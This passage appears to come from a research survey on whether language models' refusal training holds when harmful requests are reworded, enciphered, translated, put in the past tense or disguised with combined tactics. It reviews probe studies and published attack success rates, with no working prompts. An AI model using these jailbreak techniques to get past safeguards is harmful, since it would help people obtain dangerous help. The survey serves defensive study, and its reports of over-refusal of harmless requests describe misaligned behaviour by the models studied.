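| Harmless refused, encoded | 79% | 61% | 48% |
| Harm gap, encoded | 0.20 | 0.29 | 0.46 |
| Shortfall | 0.35 | 0.50 | 0.34 |

Over the whole sequence, the plain gap rose by 0.25 and the encoded gap by 0.26 (95% confidence interval 0.14 to 0.38). Zhang and colleagues conclude that the training improved both conditions by about the same amount and never narrowed the shortfall between them.

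That describes the start and end of training better than the stages between. DPO raised the plain gap by 0.24 and the encoded gap by only 0.09, so the encoded gap fell further behind. Reinforcement learning then raised the encoded gap by 0.17 and left the plain gap almost unchanged. The team considers differences below about 0.15 too small to establish with 100 requests, so the 0.17 rise is barely large enough to take seriously. The conclusion also depends on subtracting one gap from the other. As a share of the plain gap, the encoded gap grew from 36% to 58%, which looks like partial catching up.

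Nearly all the improvement came from harmless requests. Tülu's training data included harmless requests that resemble harmful ones, which its developers added to reduce over-refusal. Refusal of harmless requests fell by 29 points in plain text and by 31 points under the encoding. If none of that data used lookalike letters, the reduction in over-refusal extended to a form that training had not covered. That would be partial robustness to a single new transformation, since the final model still refused harmless requests three times as often under the encoding as in plain text.

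A test with only harmful requests would not have shown the change. Refusal of encoded harmful requests fell from 99% to 94%, a difference of five requests that could be chance. If the drop is real, it suggests that the model became less safe.

In an earlier analysis, the researchers made the opposite omission and measured the three versions only under encoding. They saw refusal of harmless requests fall and concluded that training was restoring the model's judgement of encoded text in particular. They withdrew this conclusion when measurements in plain text showed much the same fall.

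### Requests in other words

People rarely use ciphers, but they often word the same request differently. Addepalli, Yerram and colleagues (2024), in *Does Safety Training of LLMs Generalize to Semantically Related Natural Prompts?*, tested whether models still refuse harmful requests after plain rewording. They had a language model write about 1,000 rewordings of each of the 100 harmful requests in JailbreakBench, without instructing it to make them harder to refuse. GPT-4o, Gemma 2 9B and Qwen2.5 72B gave no harmful answers to the original requests. The table shows how many of the 100 requests had at least 1, 10 or 100 rewordings that drew a harmful answer.

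| Model | At least 1 | At least 10 | At least 100 | Average per request |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 67 | 38 | 6 | 22 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 53 | 24 | 4 | 15 |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 68 | 33 | 8 | 25 |

GPT-4o failed on about 2% of rewordings, but it failed at least once on two thirds of the requests. A typical user who asks once sees a failure rate close to 2%, while someone who keeps rephrasing until something works sees a rate closer to two thirds.

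Failures were also concentrated in certain requests. A third of the requests never failed in 1,000 tries, while six failed 100 times or more. If each rewording had carried an independent 2.2% chance of failure, practically every request would have failed at least once. So GPT-4o had learned to recognise some harmful requests in almost any wording and others in only some wordings.

A request's topic seems to be part of the reason. In a separate test of an older GPT-4 model, rewording succeeded at least once for eight of the ten requests about malware and hacking, but only one of the ten about physical harm. Image networks similarly learned to ignore a distortion in common classes but not in rare ones. OpenAI has not published how much safety training each topic received, so it is unclear whether the same explanation applies to GPT-4.

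The figures for at least one failure are the least reliable, because a language model graded the replies. If it wrongly marked one reply in 1,000 as harmful, 63% of requests would show at least one false failure. Such a high error rate is unlikely on clear refusals, since Addepalli and colleagues also sent each original request 100 times and found any failure in only two or three requests per model. It is more plausible where rewording had turned a request into a harmless question that the model rightly answered. The figures for at least ten failures are more reliable, and they still include between a quarter and two fifths of the requests.

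Another set of questions was more detailed and less closely related to the original requests. The same three models each gave a harmful answer to at least one of these questions for 89 to 91 of the 100 requests. Some of that increase may come from changes in meaning rather than form, so the simple rewordings are a better test of whether refusal holds when only the form changes.

Addepalli and colleagues sent no harmless requests, so their experiment cannot show whether Gemma 2 9B, which had the fewest failures of the three models, recognised harm better or just refused more. Refusal still fell sharply under mild rewording, even though rewording leaves a text easy to read and the theory of how networks learn symmetries suggests that it should be among the easiest changes to generalise over. The theory may therefore not reliably predict which changes are hardest for refusal.

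### What developers report about current models

The models in these experiments are small or old, and developers now train specifically against attempts to get past refusal. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports tests on a fixed set of prompts that automated attackers wrote to defeat earlier models. Half of the prompts came from an attacker that OpenAI had not used to produce training data. Astra refused at high rates, which OpenAI attributes to robustness training.

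In another test, attackers that were not in the training data could respond to the model's answers and try again. The model passed only if it avoided giving harmful help on every attempt. This standard is much stricter than an average refusal rate, and closer to what happens when someone rewords a request 1,000 times. Astra also did better than its predecessors on this test.

However, an unfamiliar attacker may still use transformations that Astra saw in training. OpenAI does not break down the results by transformation, so they cannot show whether Astra withstood transformations that were absent from its training or new combinations of ones it had seen. OpenAI also reports that Astra refuses fewer harmless requests than earlier models, but it measured this on ordinary difficult conversations, not on harmless requests transformed in the same ways as the attacks.

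Anthropic tested Claude Fable 5.1 on both harmful and harmless requests across the same 16 policy areas in Arabic, English, French, Hindi, Korean, Mandarin Chinese and Russian. Without a system prompt (the standing instructions that precede a conversation), 5.33% of replies to harmful requests gave some harmful help. On the claude.ai website, where the system prompt includes safety instructions, this fell to 0.47%, while refusals of harmless requests rose from zero to 0.34%. Instructions around a request can therefore change a model's failure rate more than tenfold with little increase in refusals of harmless requests, so it is important to compare different forms of a request under the same instructions.

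Most of Fable 5.1's shortfall relative to the company's previous model, Claude Opus 5, concerned illegal drugs. Fable 5.1 tended to decline the explicit request but then give related practical details. This is a problem with what the model includes in its reply, and it isn't evidence that the language of the request confused the model.

Anthropic pools the seven languages, so if each had equal weight, its overall harmless-reply rate could be consistent with about 97% in six of them and 80% in the seventh. Such a large difference seems unlikely. *Section 8*, an outside summary of the card for the earlier Claude Mythos Preview, gives an overall rate of 97.84% with minimal differences between the languages. But all seven are major languages with a lot of text on the web, so the result is weak evidence about languages that a model can read but has seen less often.

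Models can still be swayed by how a harmful request is framed. Anthropic's policy experts read transcripts of longer conversations with Mythos 5.1 (the same model as Fable 5.1, but with fewer safeguards) and found it somewhat more easily swayed than Mythos 5 by framings that could make a harmful request look legitimate. For instance, it was slightly more willing to speak as an extremist when the user presented this as an academic or historical exercise. Anthropic had noticed a similar weakness to fiction and role-play in Opus 5.

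The security company Gray Swan tested Fable 5.1, with its cybersecurity safeguards in place, using an automated attacker trained on varied strategies. The attacker obtained useful information for none of 100 harmful questions and for two of 100 questions that had both harmful and legitimate uses. The safeguards include classifiers that block requests, so the result doesn't show how much of the protection came from trained refusal.

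Fable 5.1 is no longer Anthropic's newest model. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) announced its successors in November.

### Combined changes

Bugnot, Choi and colleagues (2026) found in *Compositional Jailbreaking* that, for three older models, most pairs of changes do not reinforce each other, but some pairs defeat models that largely withstand each change alone. A developer would therefore need to examine each pair separately, because a reassuring average could hide a few pairs against which refusal fails badly.

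OpenAI's refusal results for GPT-6 Astra and Anthropic's for Fable 5.1 include neither a test on combinations of transformations held out of training nor separate refusal rates for encoded requests. Zhang and colleagues make no claim about models of this size, so it is unknown whether the largest models would judge encoded requests, as Qwen does, or refuse them wholesale, as Llama does. Anthropic already has harmful and harmless requests covering the same policy areas. Encoding both sets with pairs of transformations that the model can decode, and keeping some pairs out of training, would provide the missing measurement.

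## Whether models still represent harm when the form changes

When a model answers a harmful request in an altered form, it may have missed the harm, or it may have recognised the harm and answered anyway. Refusal rates can't distinguish these cases, but the remedies differ. A model that misses the harm must get better at extracting meaning from such text, perhaps by decoding it in writing first. If it already recognises the harm, training only has to connect that recognition to refusal. The second case offers more hope for held-out compositions, because a connection learned on some forms could work on any other form in which the model still recognises harm.

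### Probes and directions

As a language model processes text, each of its layers represents every token (a word or piece of a word) as a list of thousands of numbers, called activations. A *linear probe* is a classifier trained on these activations. It multiplies each one by a learned weight, adds up the results and labels the text harmful if the total is above a threshold.

Another common method computes a *direction* from two averages:

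v = mean activation on harmful requests − mean activation on harmless requests

Researchers usually scale v to a length of 1. Suppose activations had only two numbers, and plain requests averaged (3, 1) when harmful and (1, 1) when harmless. The difference is (2, 0), which scales to (1, 0), so a request's score along this direction is its first number. A threshold of 2 separates the two groups.

Now suppose that reversing the text moves harmful requests to (3, 4) and harmless ones to (1, 4). The second number changes a lot, but the old threshold still works. If reversal instead moves both groups to (1, 4), the harm signal is lost and the probe classifies every request as harmless.

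Two directions have a cosine similarity of 1 if they point the same way and 0 if they are at right angles. Researchers test whether a direction affects behaviour by adding it to a model's activations as it runs, which is called steering. *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* (2024) reports that adding one "refusal direction" made models refuse harmless instructions.

### What safety training changes in the weights

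Jain, Lubana and colleagues (2024), in *What Makes and Breaks Safety Fine-tuning?*, trained small transformers on an artificial language in which every input combines tasks with the text they apply to. Whether an input is unsafe depends on the combination. In English, for example, asking how to design a bomb is harmful, but asking how to design a bicycle or asking about the history of bombs is not. Safety training taught the models to give an empty reply to unsafe combinations.

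To reproduce mismatched generalization, the team left some task symbols out of safety training. Each omitted symbol did exactly the same thing as one in the training, just as a foreign word can mean the same as an English one.

Safety training separated the activations into a safe cluster and an unsafe one. The cause was a small change in the weights:

ΔW = weights after safety training − weights before it

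This change strongly affected unsafe inputs but barely affected safe ones. It also made the unsafe cluster simpler, with about 62% of its variance along a single direction, compared with 12% for the safe cluster. When the researchers moved the weights further along ΔW than supervised training had, the model resisted altered inputs better and still did well on safe ones. Llama-2 7B and Llama-3 8B also formed separate clusters for safe and unsafe inputs after safety training.

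Inputs that escaped refusal had activations close to those of safe inputs, and ΔW barely affected them. This included inputs with the omitted symbols, so the models seem not to have represented these inputs as harmful. However, Jain and colleagues analysed only the inputs that escaped refusal, so their comparison doesn't cover every input with the omitted symbols. Also, in their artificial language, only safety training marks a combination as unsafe. A real language model is pretrained on a great deal of text about crime and injury, and it might represent harm in a way that its refusal training never connected to refusal.

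### Recognising harm without refusing

Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025) found evidence for the claim in their paper's title, *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*. They compared activations at the last token of the user's instruction with those at the last token of the whole prompt, which comes after the markers that end the user's turn. They used plain instructions covering all four combinations of harmful or harmless and refused or answered.

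At the end of the instruction, activations clustered by harmfulness, even when the model wrongly answered or refused. At the end of the prompt, they clustered by whether the model would refuse. So a harmful instruction that the model answered was close to other harmful instructions at the end of the instruction, but close to harmless ones at the end of the prompt. Zhao and colleagues report that the harmfulness and refusal directions in Llama 2 had a cosine similarity of only about 0.1.

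Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that the later clusters might still reflect harmfulness if the model had misjudged some instructions by then. To separate the two explanations, they asked models to answer "Certainly" or "No" to whether a request, such as one about making a cake, could cause harm. Adding the harmfulness direction changed the answer to "Certainly", while adding the refusal direction generally left it at "No".

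Only the first half of this result is strong evidence. In the online discussion of *LLMs encode harmfulness and refusal separately*, a reader pointed out that "No" is an answer to the question, not a refusal. One of the researchers replied that the refusal direction may work shallowly, by making the model produce words typical of refusals. If so, the direction would make "No" more likely however the model judged the cake, so an unchanged "No" doesn't show that the model's judgement stayed the same.

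Zhao and colleagues also examined altered requests that had got past refusal. The refusal signal was generally weak, but the harmfulness signal remained strong for some kinds of request. They built a detector from the harmfulness signal and tested it on harmful requests that had got past Qwen2's refusal through persuasion. It identified 75% of them, compared with 17.8% for Llama Guard 3, a separate model trained to detect unsafe text. In most of these cases, Qwen2 had represented the request as harmful but still answered it.

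Other changes of form do hide the harm. *HARC* (Chua, Wu and colleagues, 2026) measured the harmfulness and refusal signals in Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B for three kinds of altered request that the models had answered. Requests framed with a persona kept the harmfulness signal but lost the refusal signal. Requests disguised as code had neither, and their activations resembled those of harmless requests. Requests reworded by another model activated the refusal signal but suppressed the harmfulness signal. Since the models answered these too, an active refusal signal does not guarantee a refusal.

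The harmfulness signal returned once the models began to reply. Over the first 32 tokens of the reply, it was about as strong for the persona and reworded requests as for ordinary harmful text, but weaker for the code requests. The models could therefore detect harm in their replies after failing to detect it in the requests, but usually too late to switch to a refusal.

These differences affected how well training worked. When Chua and colleagues trained Llama to activate the two signals together, the success rate fell from 47% to 6% for reworded requests, but only from 35% to 29% for code requests. They attribute the smaller improvement to the lack of a harm signal to build on.

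### Whether failures share a cause

In *What Features in Prompts Jailbreak LLMs?*, Kirch, Weisser and colleagues (2025) tested whether a probe that predicts refusal failures on some forms of request also predicts them on others, as it would if every change of form defeated refusal in the same way. They ran 10,800 prompts, based on 300 harmful requests and 35 ways of altering them, through five open models of 3 to 8 billion parameters. An automatic grader recorded whether each reply was harmful. They then used probes to predict that result from the model's activations at the last token of the prompt. Half of the examples were successful jailbreaks, so guessing would be right 50% of the time.

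When the test prompts used the same 35 kinds of alteration as the training prompts, the probes' accuracy was above 80% for three models and at least 70% for the other two. The researchers then left each of the ten most successful kinds out of training in turn. On the kind left out, average accuracy was typically below 70%, and many probes did worse than guessing. Probes for Ministral 8B, which the researchers describe as lacking safety fine-tuning, did consistently better on unfamiliar kinds than the other models' probes.

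Small neural networks used as probes were no better than linear probes at finding features common to all kinds of failure, so the simplicity of linear probes isn't the only reason for the poor transfer. Kirch and colleagues conclude that different alterations exploit different features of the prompt.

These probes predicted whether a request would succeed, not whether it was harmful, and every request in the dataset was harmful. A model could represent the harm equally well in all 35 forms and still fail for different reasons in each. The result is therefore weak evidence about whether models recognize harm across forms, and stronger evidence that fixing one kind of failure may leave others in place.

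### Translation as the best case

Safety training is most likely to carry over to a new form when the model already represents requests in that form much as it represents them in plain English. Translation into a widely used language is the clearest example.

In *Preference Tuning For Toxicity Mitigation Generalizes Across Languages*, Li, Yong and Bach (2024) trained six multilingual models with DPO on 24,576 pairs of toxic and non-toxic English texts. They then had each model continue about 1,000 toxic prompts in each of 17 languages, 25 times per prompt. The table shows how often at least one of the 25 continuations was toxic, averaged over the languages.

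| Model | Before English training | After |
|---|---|---|
| mGPT 1.3B | 46.8% | 3.9% |
| BLOOM 1.7B | 45.6% | 6.3% |
| BLOOM 7.1B | 49.2% | 14.5% |
| Llama 2 7B | 55.5% | 21.4% |
| Llama 3 8B | 64.2% | 20.1% |
| Aya-23 8B | 56.8% | 23.2% |

The larger models improved less, probably because the team adjusted under 2% of those models' parameters. Training also made every model's text somewhat less fluent.

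To explain the transfer, the researchers used an English toxicity probe to find 36 of mGPT's 196,608 neurons that contributed to toxic text. Before the DPO training, toxic prompts in many languages activated these neurons. Several of the neurons promoted related words in multiple languages at once. DPO training in English made them less active in all 17 languages. Lowering their activity directly cut average toxicity from 0.175 to 0.032, so they were a cause of the toxic text.

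The reduction in toxicity transferred better to languages that mGPT represented more like English. Li and colleagues measured this similarity by how often they could identify a sentence's English translation from its activations, and it had a correlation of 0.73 with the reduction in toxicity. Toxicity fell least in Hindi, Korean, Arabic and Czech, which also had the least pretraining text.

However, avoiding toxic language is easier than refusing harmful requests, because a model can do it by suppressing certain words as it writes, without judging the request. Li and colleagues note that earlier studies found limited transfer of refusal between languages, even to Chinese.

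Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Refusal Direction is Universal Across Safety-Aligned Languages*, translated 572 harmful requests into 13 languages and computed a refusal direction for each language. The directions were nearly parallel. When the English direction was added to Gemma 2 9B, the share of harmful requests it answered fell from 58% to 28% in Yoruba and to zero in most other languages. But adding the refusal direction also makes models refuse harmless requests, so this shows that the languages share a mechanism for refusing, not that the model's judgement improved.

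Wang and colleagues argue that translated requests bypass refusal because the models separate harmful from harmless requests less clearly outside English. They measured separation with the silhouette score, which runs from −1 to 1 and is high when each request is much closer to its own group than to the other.

| Language | Llama 3.1 8B, harmful answered | Llama, separation | Gemma 2 9B, harmful answered | Gemma, separation |
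|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 1.9% | 0.496 | 0.4% | 0.306 |
| German | 3.5% | 0.218 | 1.4% | 0.288 |
| Chinese | 11.9% | 0.227 | 3.1% | 0.283 |
| Thai | 10.0% | 0.241 | 4.5% | 0.276 |
| Yoruba | 82.9% | 0.317 | 56.6% | 0.230 |

In Gemma, each drop in separation from one language to the next comes with more harmful answers, which fits the explanation. In Llama, only the contrast between English and the other languages fits. German has the lowest separation but few harmful answers, while Yoruba has the second-highest separation and by far the most harmful answers. The researchers suggest that Yoruba's harmful requests form a tight cluster that is still poorly separated from the harmless ones, which would inflate the separation score. Weak separation may be part of the cause, but in Llama it doesn't predict which languages get more harmful answers.

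Kompella and Mahajan (2026) argue in *Decided Upstream, Written Late* that the main failure occurs after the model recognizes harm. They studied Sarvam-30B, a reasoning model for English and Indian languages, using 100 harmful requests, each paired with a closely matched harmless one, in six languages. A probe identified a prompt's language with 99.6% accuracy in an early layer but only 40% in a middle layer (chance is 17%). In the same middle layer, the English harmfulness direction had a cosine similarity of about 0.90 with those of the five Indian languages.

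The model had therefore discarded much of the form and kept a shared signal of harm. Strengthening that signal at each step of the reply made the model refuse 65% of the harmful requests it had previously answered, and only 4% of harmless ones. Adding a random direction of the same size made it refuse about 13% of the harmful requests.

The languages diverged again later in the network. Sarvam-30B is a mixture-of-experts model, which sends each token through a few of its many subnetworks, or experts. Of the ten experts most associated with harm in English, each Indian language shared five to seven in the middle layer but at most two in the last. Kompella and Mahajan suggest this may be why refusal can fail in one language but not another.

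Their account is compatible with that of Wang and colleagues, because the harmfulness signal in Sarvam-30B was also about one and a half times as strong in English as in the Indian languages. A translated request may produce a signal in the right direction that is too weak to trigger refusal reliably. In that case, training on a few languages could strengthen the connection between the signal and refusal in others, if the model represents harm similarly in all of them.

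### Whether ciphers have a shared representation

In mGPT, the multilingual neurons existed before any safety training, which suggests that pretraining creates much of this shared representation. *harmfulness directions in olmo*, an exploratory study of the OLMo model, found similar evidence for harmfulness in general. Directions taken from late in pretraining steered the finished model modestly, while directions from any later stage of training steered it much more. Pretraining seems to create a rough representation of harm, which later training strengthens or connects to behaviour.

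A model can learn that Hindi and English words play similar roles because people write about the same subjects in both languages. Ciphers have much less of this support, since almost nobody writes about cooking, law or medicine in text with every letter shifted by 12 places. A model has to decode such text letter by letter before it can use what it knows about the words. Some models can't do this even for common encodings. *Large Language Models Generate Harmful Responses Using a Distinct Mechanism* (2026) reports that none of the tested models could decode a shift of 13.

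*Trojan-Speak* (2026) reports that a probe trained to detect harm in plain text did no better than chance on enciphered text that models couldn't read, but was almost perfect once the models had learned to read it. A model that reads a cipher fluently may therefore be able to use its plain-text representation of harm, without needing a separate one for the cipher.

Refusal training is less likely to help with combined transformations that a model can undo only in writing, because while reading the request, the model would have no harm signal to connect to refusal. The signal could appear once the model had written the plain text, much as it returned in the replies that Chua and colleagues studied.

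### What probes cannot show

A probe can learn the form of its training examples instead of their harmfulness. Suppose the second number in the earlier example measures how blunt a request is, and the harmful training requests are all blunt, averaging (3, 3), while the harmless ones are polite, averaging (1, 1). The direction between these averages is diagonal, so the probe adds the two numbers and flags a request as harmful if the sum is above 4. This works perfectly on similar requests, but it misses a polite harmful request at (3, 0.5), which scores 3.5, and flags a blunt harmless one at (1, 4), which scores 5.

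*False Sense of Security* (2025) reports that harm probes were over 98% accurate on prompts like those they were trained on, but their accuracy fell by 15 to 99 percentage points on prompts from other sources, and some got almost every answer wrong. The study concludes that the probes had learned superficial patterns. High accuracy on familiar prompts is therefore poor evidence that a model represents harm independently of a request's form. Using matched harmful and harmless requests, as Kompella and Mahajan did, makes superficial patterns less useful to a probe, and testing on unfamiliar forms can show whether the probe relies on them.

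If a probe trained on plain text fails on the new form, the model may still represent harm there, but along a different direction. Researchers can check by training a second probe on the new form. If that probe succeeds, the activations contain information about harm, but a refusal mechanism that developed on plain text might not respond to it. The second probe also needs testing on topics it wasn't trained on, because it could succeed just by learning what a few harmful words look like in cipher.

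A reliable probe shows that information is present in a model, but not that the model uses it. In Sarvam-30B, one direction clearly separated the requests the model refused from those it answered, but adding that direction produced a refusal in at most one of five trials. The harmfulness direction did change the model's behaviour. Steering is a stronger test than probing, but it can push activations to values that ordinary prompts never produce, so it may show what a signal could do more than what it normally does.

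Researchers could apply a plain-text probe to matched harmful and harmless requests written in a held-out composition, and measure the harm gap on the same requests. If the probe separates the two groups but the harm gap is small, researchers can steer the model along the probe's direction to test whether a stronger signal makes it refuse the harmful requests again without also refusing the harmless ones.

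## Training refusal on transformed requests

If a model recognises harm in a transformed request but answers it anyway, the direct remedy is to add such requests to its refusal training. This may not make the model refuse requests that combine transformations in ways the training didn't include. Testing whether it does requires leaving kinds of transformation, or combinations of them, out of training, but most experiments have left out only particular requests.

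### One rewording

In *Does Refusal Training in LLMs Generalize to the Past Tense?*, Andriushchenko and Flammarion (2024) found that a very mild change, rewording requests in the past tense, got many harmful requests past the leading models of the time. The same change turns "How do people bake bread?" into "How did people bake bread?" GPT-3.5 Turbo refused all the direct requests, but for 74% of them it gave a harmful answer to at least one of 20 past-tense rewordings.

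They then fine-tuned GPT-3.5 Turbo on 394 past-tense rewordings of 50 harmful requests, each paired with a short refusal, and tested it on 50 other requests. They mixed in ordinary conversations so the model would not learn to refuse everything. They measured over-refusal with 100 harmless requests on the same topics as the harmful ones.

| Refusals as a share of training data | Harmful requests answered at least once in 20 attempts | Harmless requests refused |
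|---|---|---|
| No extra training | 74% | 3% |
| 2% | 24% | 6% |
| 5% | 0% | 22% |
| 10% | 2% | 32% |
| 30% | 0% | 61% |

When refusals made up 5% of the data, none of the 50 test requests got a harmful answer in 20 attempts. With so few requests, the true failure rate could still be as high as about 6%. Every mix had the same number of refusals, so over-refusal rose because the number of ordinary conversations fell, from about 19,000 in the first mix to about 900 in the last. The 2% mix compared well with Llama 3 8B, which refused 19% of the harmless requests and failed on 27% of the harmful ones.

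This experiment tested the fine-tuned models on requests left out of training, but reworded them in the same way as the training requests. Andriushchenko and Flammarion had also tested future-tense rewordings on the original model, but report no future-tense results for the fine-tuned versions. Those results would have shown whether learning to refuse requests in one tense helped with another.

The over-refusal figures may also be too low for questions about the past, because the harmless requests kept their original wording. *Deactivating Refusal Triggers* argues that safety training can teach a model to associate refusal with harmless cues that happen to accompany harmful requests, so that the cues alone cause refusals. All 394 added refusals were responses to past-tense questions, so the past tense could have become such a cue, which might lead the model to refuse ordinary questions about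 history.

### Combined tactics with harmless counterparts

*WildTeaming at Scale* (2024) introduced WildJailbreak, a much larger public training set that includes harmless prompts in the same forms as the harmful ones. The team extracted 5,688 distinct tactics from real users' conversations with chatbots, including changes of style, genre and formatting. Language models rewrote each harmful request using two to seven randomly chosen tactics, and the team produced disguised harmless requests in a similar way. Including the plain requests, the set has about 262,000 pairs of prompts and replies.

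The team fine-tuned Llama 2 7B on 300,000 general examples and 200,000 examples from WildJailbreak. The WildJailbreak examples were split equally among plain harmful, plain harmless, disguised harmful and disguised harmless prompts. The team also trained versions without some of these groups. The last column of the table shows results on human-written disguised requests from a separate collection.

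| Safety data | Plain harmful answered | Disguised harmful answered | Disguised harmless refused | Separate collection answered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 59.1% | 71.0% | 0.8% | 66.0% |
| All four groups | 3.1% | 1.7% | 1.6% | 14.0% |
| Plain only | 1.9% | 57.5% | 1.2% | 43.7% |
| Disguised only | 20.8% | 2.5% | 2.8% | 16.0% |
| Harmful only | 5.7% | 0.2% | 54.4% | 36.7% |
| Disguised harmful only | 32.1% | 1.0% | 54.8% | 44.3% |

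Training on plain requests nearly eliminated harmful answers to them but only reduced harmful answers to disguised requests from 71.0% to 57.5%. Wei and colleagues described this failure as mismatched generalization, and here it appeared in a model whose safety data the team chose itself. A model trained only on disguised requests still answered 20.8% of plain harmful ones, so refusal did not fully carry over in that direction either.

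The models trained only on harmful prompts refused more than half of the disguised harmless prompts. The model trained on both plain and disguised harmful prompts refused 10.0% of plain harmless prompts, close to the 8.8% refused by the model trained on all four groups. Testing for over-refusal with only plain prompts would therefore have missed the problem.

Adding harmless prompts also seems to have improved refusal of unfamiliar attacks. The share of the separate collection that the model answered fell from 36.7% to 14.0% when the team added harmless prompts to the harmful ones, and from 44.3% to 16.0% when both groups were disguised. One plausible reason is that the model could no longer do well in training by refusing anything disguised. The training mixes may also have differed in size, which could explain some of the improvement.

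Most combinations of tactics in WildJailbreak's test were probably new to the model, although the team did not design the test to measure this. The 5,688 tactics form about 16 million pairs. A prompt with seven tactics contains 21 pairs, so the 50,000 disguised harmful prompts in training could include at most about a million different pairs. The model's 1.7% failure rate is therefore encouraging evidence that refusal can hold against new combinations of mostly familiar tactics.

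It is weaker evidence about ciphers or translation, because a language model asked to apply several tactics at once may blend them or leave some out. The test prompts also came from the same process as the training prompts and used the same range of two to seven tactics. A model trained on tens of thousands of such prompts might do well because nearly every test prompt resembles one it learned to refuse.

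### Variety and unfamiliar variants

Peng, Michael and colleagues (2024), in *Rapid Response*, tested defences built from as little as one successful example of each of six attack strategies. They had a language model try to write 1,000 variants per strategy, aimed at other harmful requests. Their most effective defence used these variants to train a separate classifier that screens prompts before they reach the main model, so the results concern filtering rather than the model's own refusals.

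With one example per strategy, the classifier reduced the success rate of familiar attacks by 99.6% and of unfamiliar variants by 93.6%. The success rate for unfamiliar variants was still 6.4% of its original value, sixteen times the 0.4% that remained for familiar attacks. Training on the full set of generated variants, rather than only the original examples, lowered the average success rate across both kinds of test from 12% to about 1.3%.

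Peng and colleagues also tested a defence that only searched for character patterns. With one example per strategy, it cut familiar attacks more than fifteenfold, but on unfamiliar variants it lost much more of its effect than the trained classifier did. A defence can therefore do well on familiar attacks by matching the surface of the text.

The unfamiliar variants tested several kinds of generalization. The variant for cipher attacks used a different cipher. The variant for another strategy added word and spelling changes that appeared in training only with a different strategy. This second variant is close to a test of familiar transformations in a new combination, but the 93.6% figure averages its result with those for the other strategies.

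The harmless prompts were ordinary user requests, both in training and in the test. A classifier that blocked everything in cipher could have scored just as well, so the low false-alarm rate is weak evidence of how well the classifier handles harmless ciphered text. The generated variants also had errors. In one cipher example, the decoded text did not faithfully express the intended request. A developer can avoid this kind of error by using a simple program to encipher requests.

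In an ablation on Llama 3.1 8B, *TRIDENT* (2025) compared training sets that disguised the same harmful instructions using either a single tactic or many. Training on many tactics produced the safest model, and training also helped against new tactics similar to those in the training set. *Harmful Prompt Laundering* (2025) tested refusal training on one encoding. After the first pass through the data, attacks using an unfamiliar encoding also succeeded less often than before, but they still worked more often than attacks using the familiar one.

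More examples of the same kind may add little. In *Reasoned Safety Alignment*, Cao, Xu and colleagues (2025) extended WildJailbreak with three more methods of disguise, applied to both harmful and harmless requests. They found that training on 500 examples could work about as well as training on all 80,426. However, they also trained the model to reason about a draft answer before replying, so this result may not hold for ordinary refusal training.

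Test designs have improved as well. *SDGO* (2025) trains on four methods of disguise, applied to both harmful and harmless requests. It then tests two of those methods on harmful requests from another collection, and two new methods on requests from the original collection. This separates robustness to new requests from robustness to new transformations. *AttentionSwitch* (2026) trains on plain harmful requests and two types of attack, then tests on those and six new types. But five of the six new types, like one of the types in training, use automated optimization with access to the model's weights. Success on those five may show little more than robustness to attacks similar to those in training.

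### Refusal near the training prompts and far from them

Varied training prompts could help by teaching the model a general rule, or by placing more test prompts close to a training prompt. Wang, Garcia Bourrée and colleagues (2026) investigated this in *The Evaluation Game* by measuring how refusal changes with distance from the training data.

The researchers selected 47 disguised harmful prompts from WildJailbreak and fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B, Mistral 7B and Qwen2.5 7B to refuse them, adjusting only a small number of added parameters. They repeated the prompts until each model had trained on 1,600 examples, counting repeats. They then tested each model on 2,999 other prompts from the same part of WildJailbreak, sampled ten replies to each prompt, and used another language model to label refusals.

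To measure distance, they represented each prompt by an embedding, a list of numbers that summarises the original model's activations on it. A test prompt's distance is the gap between its embedding and that of the nearest training prompt, rescaled so that the closest test prompt scores 0 and the farthest scores 1. They tried several ways of computing embeddings, and the table uses the one that gave the clearest results.

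| Model | Average refusal before training | Average refusal after | Fitted refusal near training prompts | Fitted refusal far from them |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama | 29.9% | 80.8% | 100% (distance up to 0.04) | 22% (beyond 0.47) |
| Mistral | 12.1% | 85.6% | 96% (up to 0.14) | 57% (beyond 0.43) |
| Qwen | 28.5% | 73.6% | 87% (up to 0.20) | 26% (beyond 0.37) |

The fitted refusal rate falls linearly between the near and far distances. For Llama, a prompt at distance 0.25 is a little under halfway between them, so the fitted rate is about 62%.

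The high averages after training mostly reflect the choice of test prompts. Wang and colleagues selected 2,615 of the 2,999 test prompts because they were close to the training prompts, and only 384 at random. A random sample of WildJailbreak would contain a larger share of distant prompts, which the models refused less often.

Refusal clearly varied with distance in all three models, but the strength of the effect depended on the embedding. With one alternative embedding, Mistral's fitted refusal rate was 86% across about half of the distance range and 58% at the far end, and the statistical evidence that distance had any effect was much weaker. The fitted curves show the refusal rate after training, not the increase over the original model's rate. If the original model already refused nearby prompts more often, some of the fall with distance existed before training.

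The training had little effect on ability. Scores on a 200-question knowledge test changed by no more than 2 percentage points, and a measure of how well the models predict ordinary text changed by less than 5%. The models refused at most one of 30 plain harmless prompts, but they were not tested on disguised ones. In the ablations in *WildTeaming at Scale*, training only on disguised harmful prompts caused models to refuse disguised harmless prompts, while refusals of plain harmless prompts stayed low. The models tested here could have the same problem.

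This experiment held out individual prompts from the same dataset rather than whole kinds of transformation. Many of the test prompts probably combined tactics in new ways, but Wang and colleagues did not sort them by tactic. A prompt can also be far from the training set in topic, form, or both. The results show that training on a few prompts mostly affected refusal of prompts close to them, but not how much of the fall in refusal came from changes in form.

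They also suggest a simple explanation for WildJailbreak's success. With 50,000 disguised harmful prompts in training, most test prompts from the same source may have closely resembled a training prompt, so even a model whose refusals generalised only to very similar prompts would do well.

### A game between an evaluator and a trainer

Wang and colleagues use this idea of local reach to model repeated safety testing as a game. In each round, an evaluator sends a request in some form, and a trainer adds that request and transformed copies of earlier ones to the training data. Training on one prompt covers every prompt within distance ε. The evaluator's prompt is a miss if no training example covers it when it arrives.

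The simplest example places the queries on a circle with a circumference of 1. The evaluator can move a query 1/p of the way around the circle, and the trainer can move one 1/q of the way. With p = 5 and q = 3, the evaluator visits 0, 1/5, 2/5, 3/5 and 4/5 in order, and the trainer can shift any query it has received by 1/3 or 2/3.

The threshold for useful shifts is

ε* = gcd(p, q) / (p × q) = 1/15

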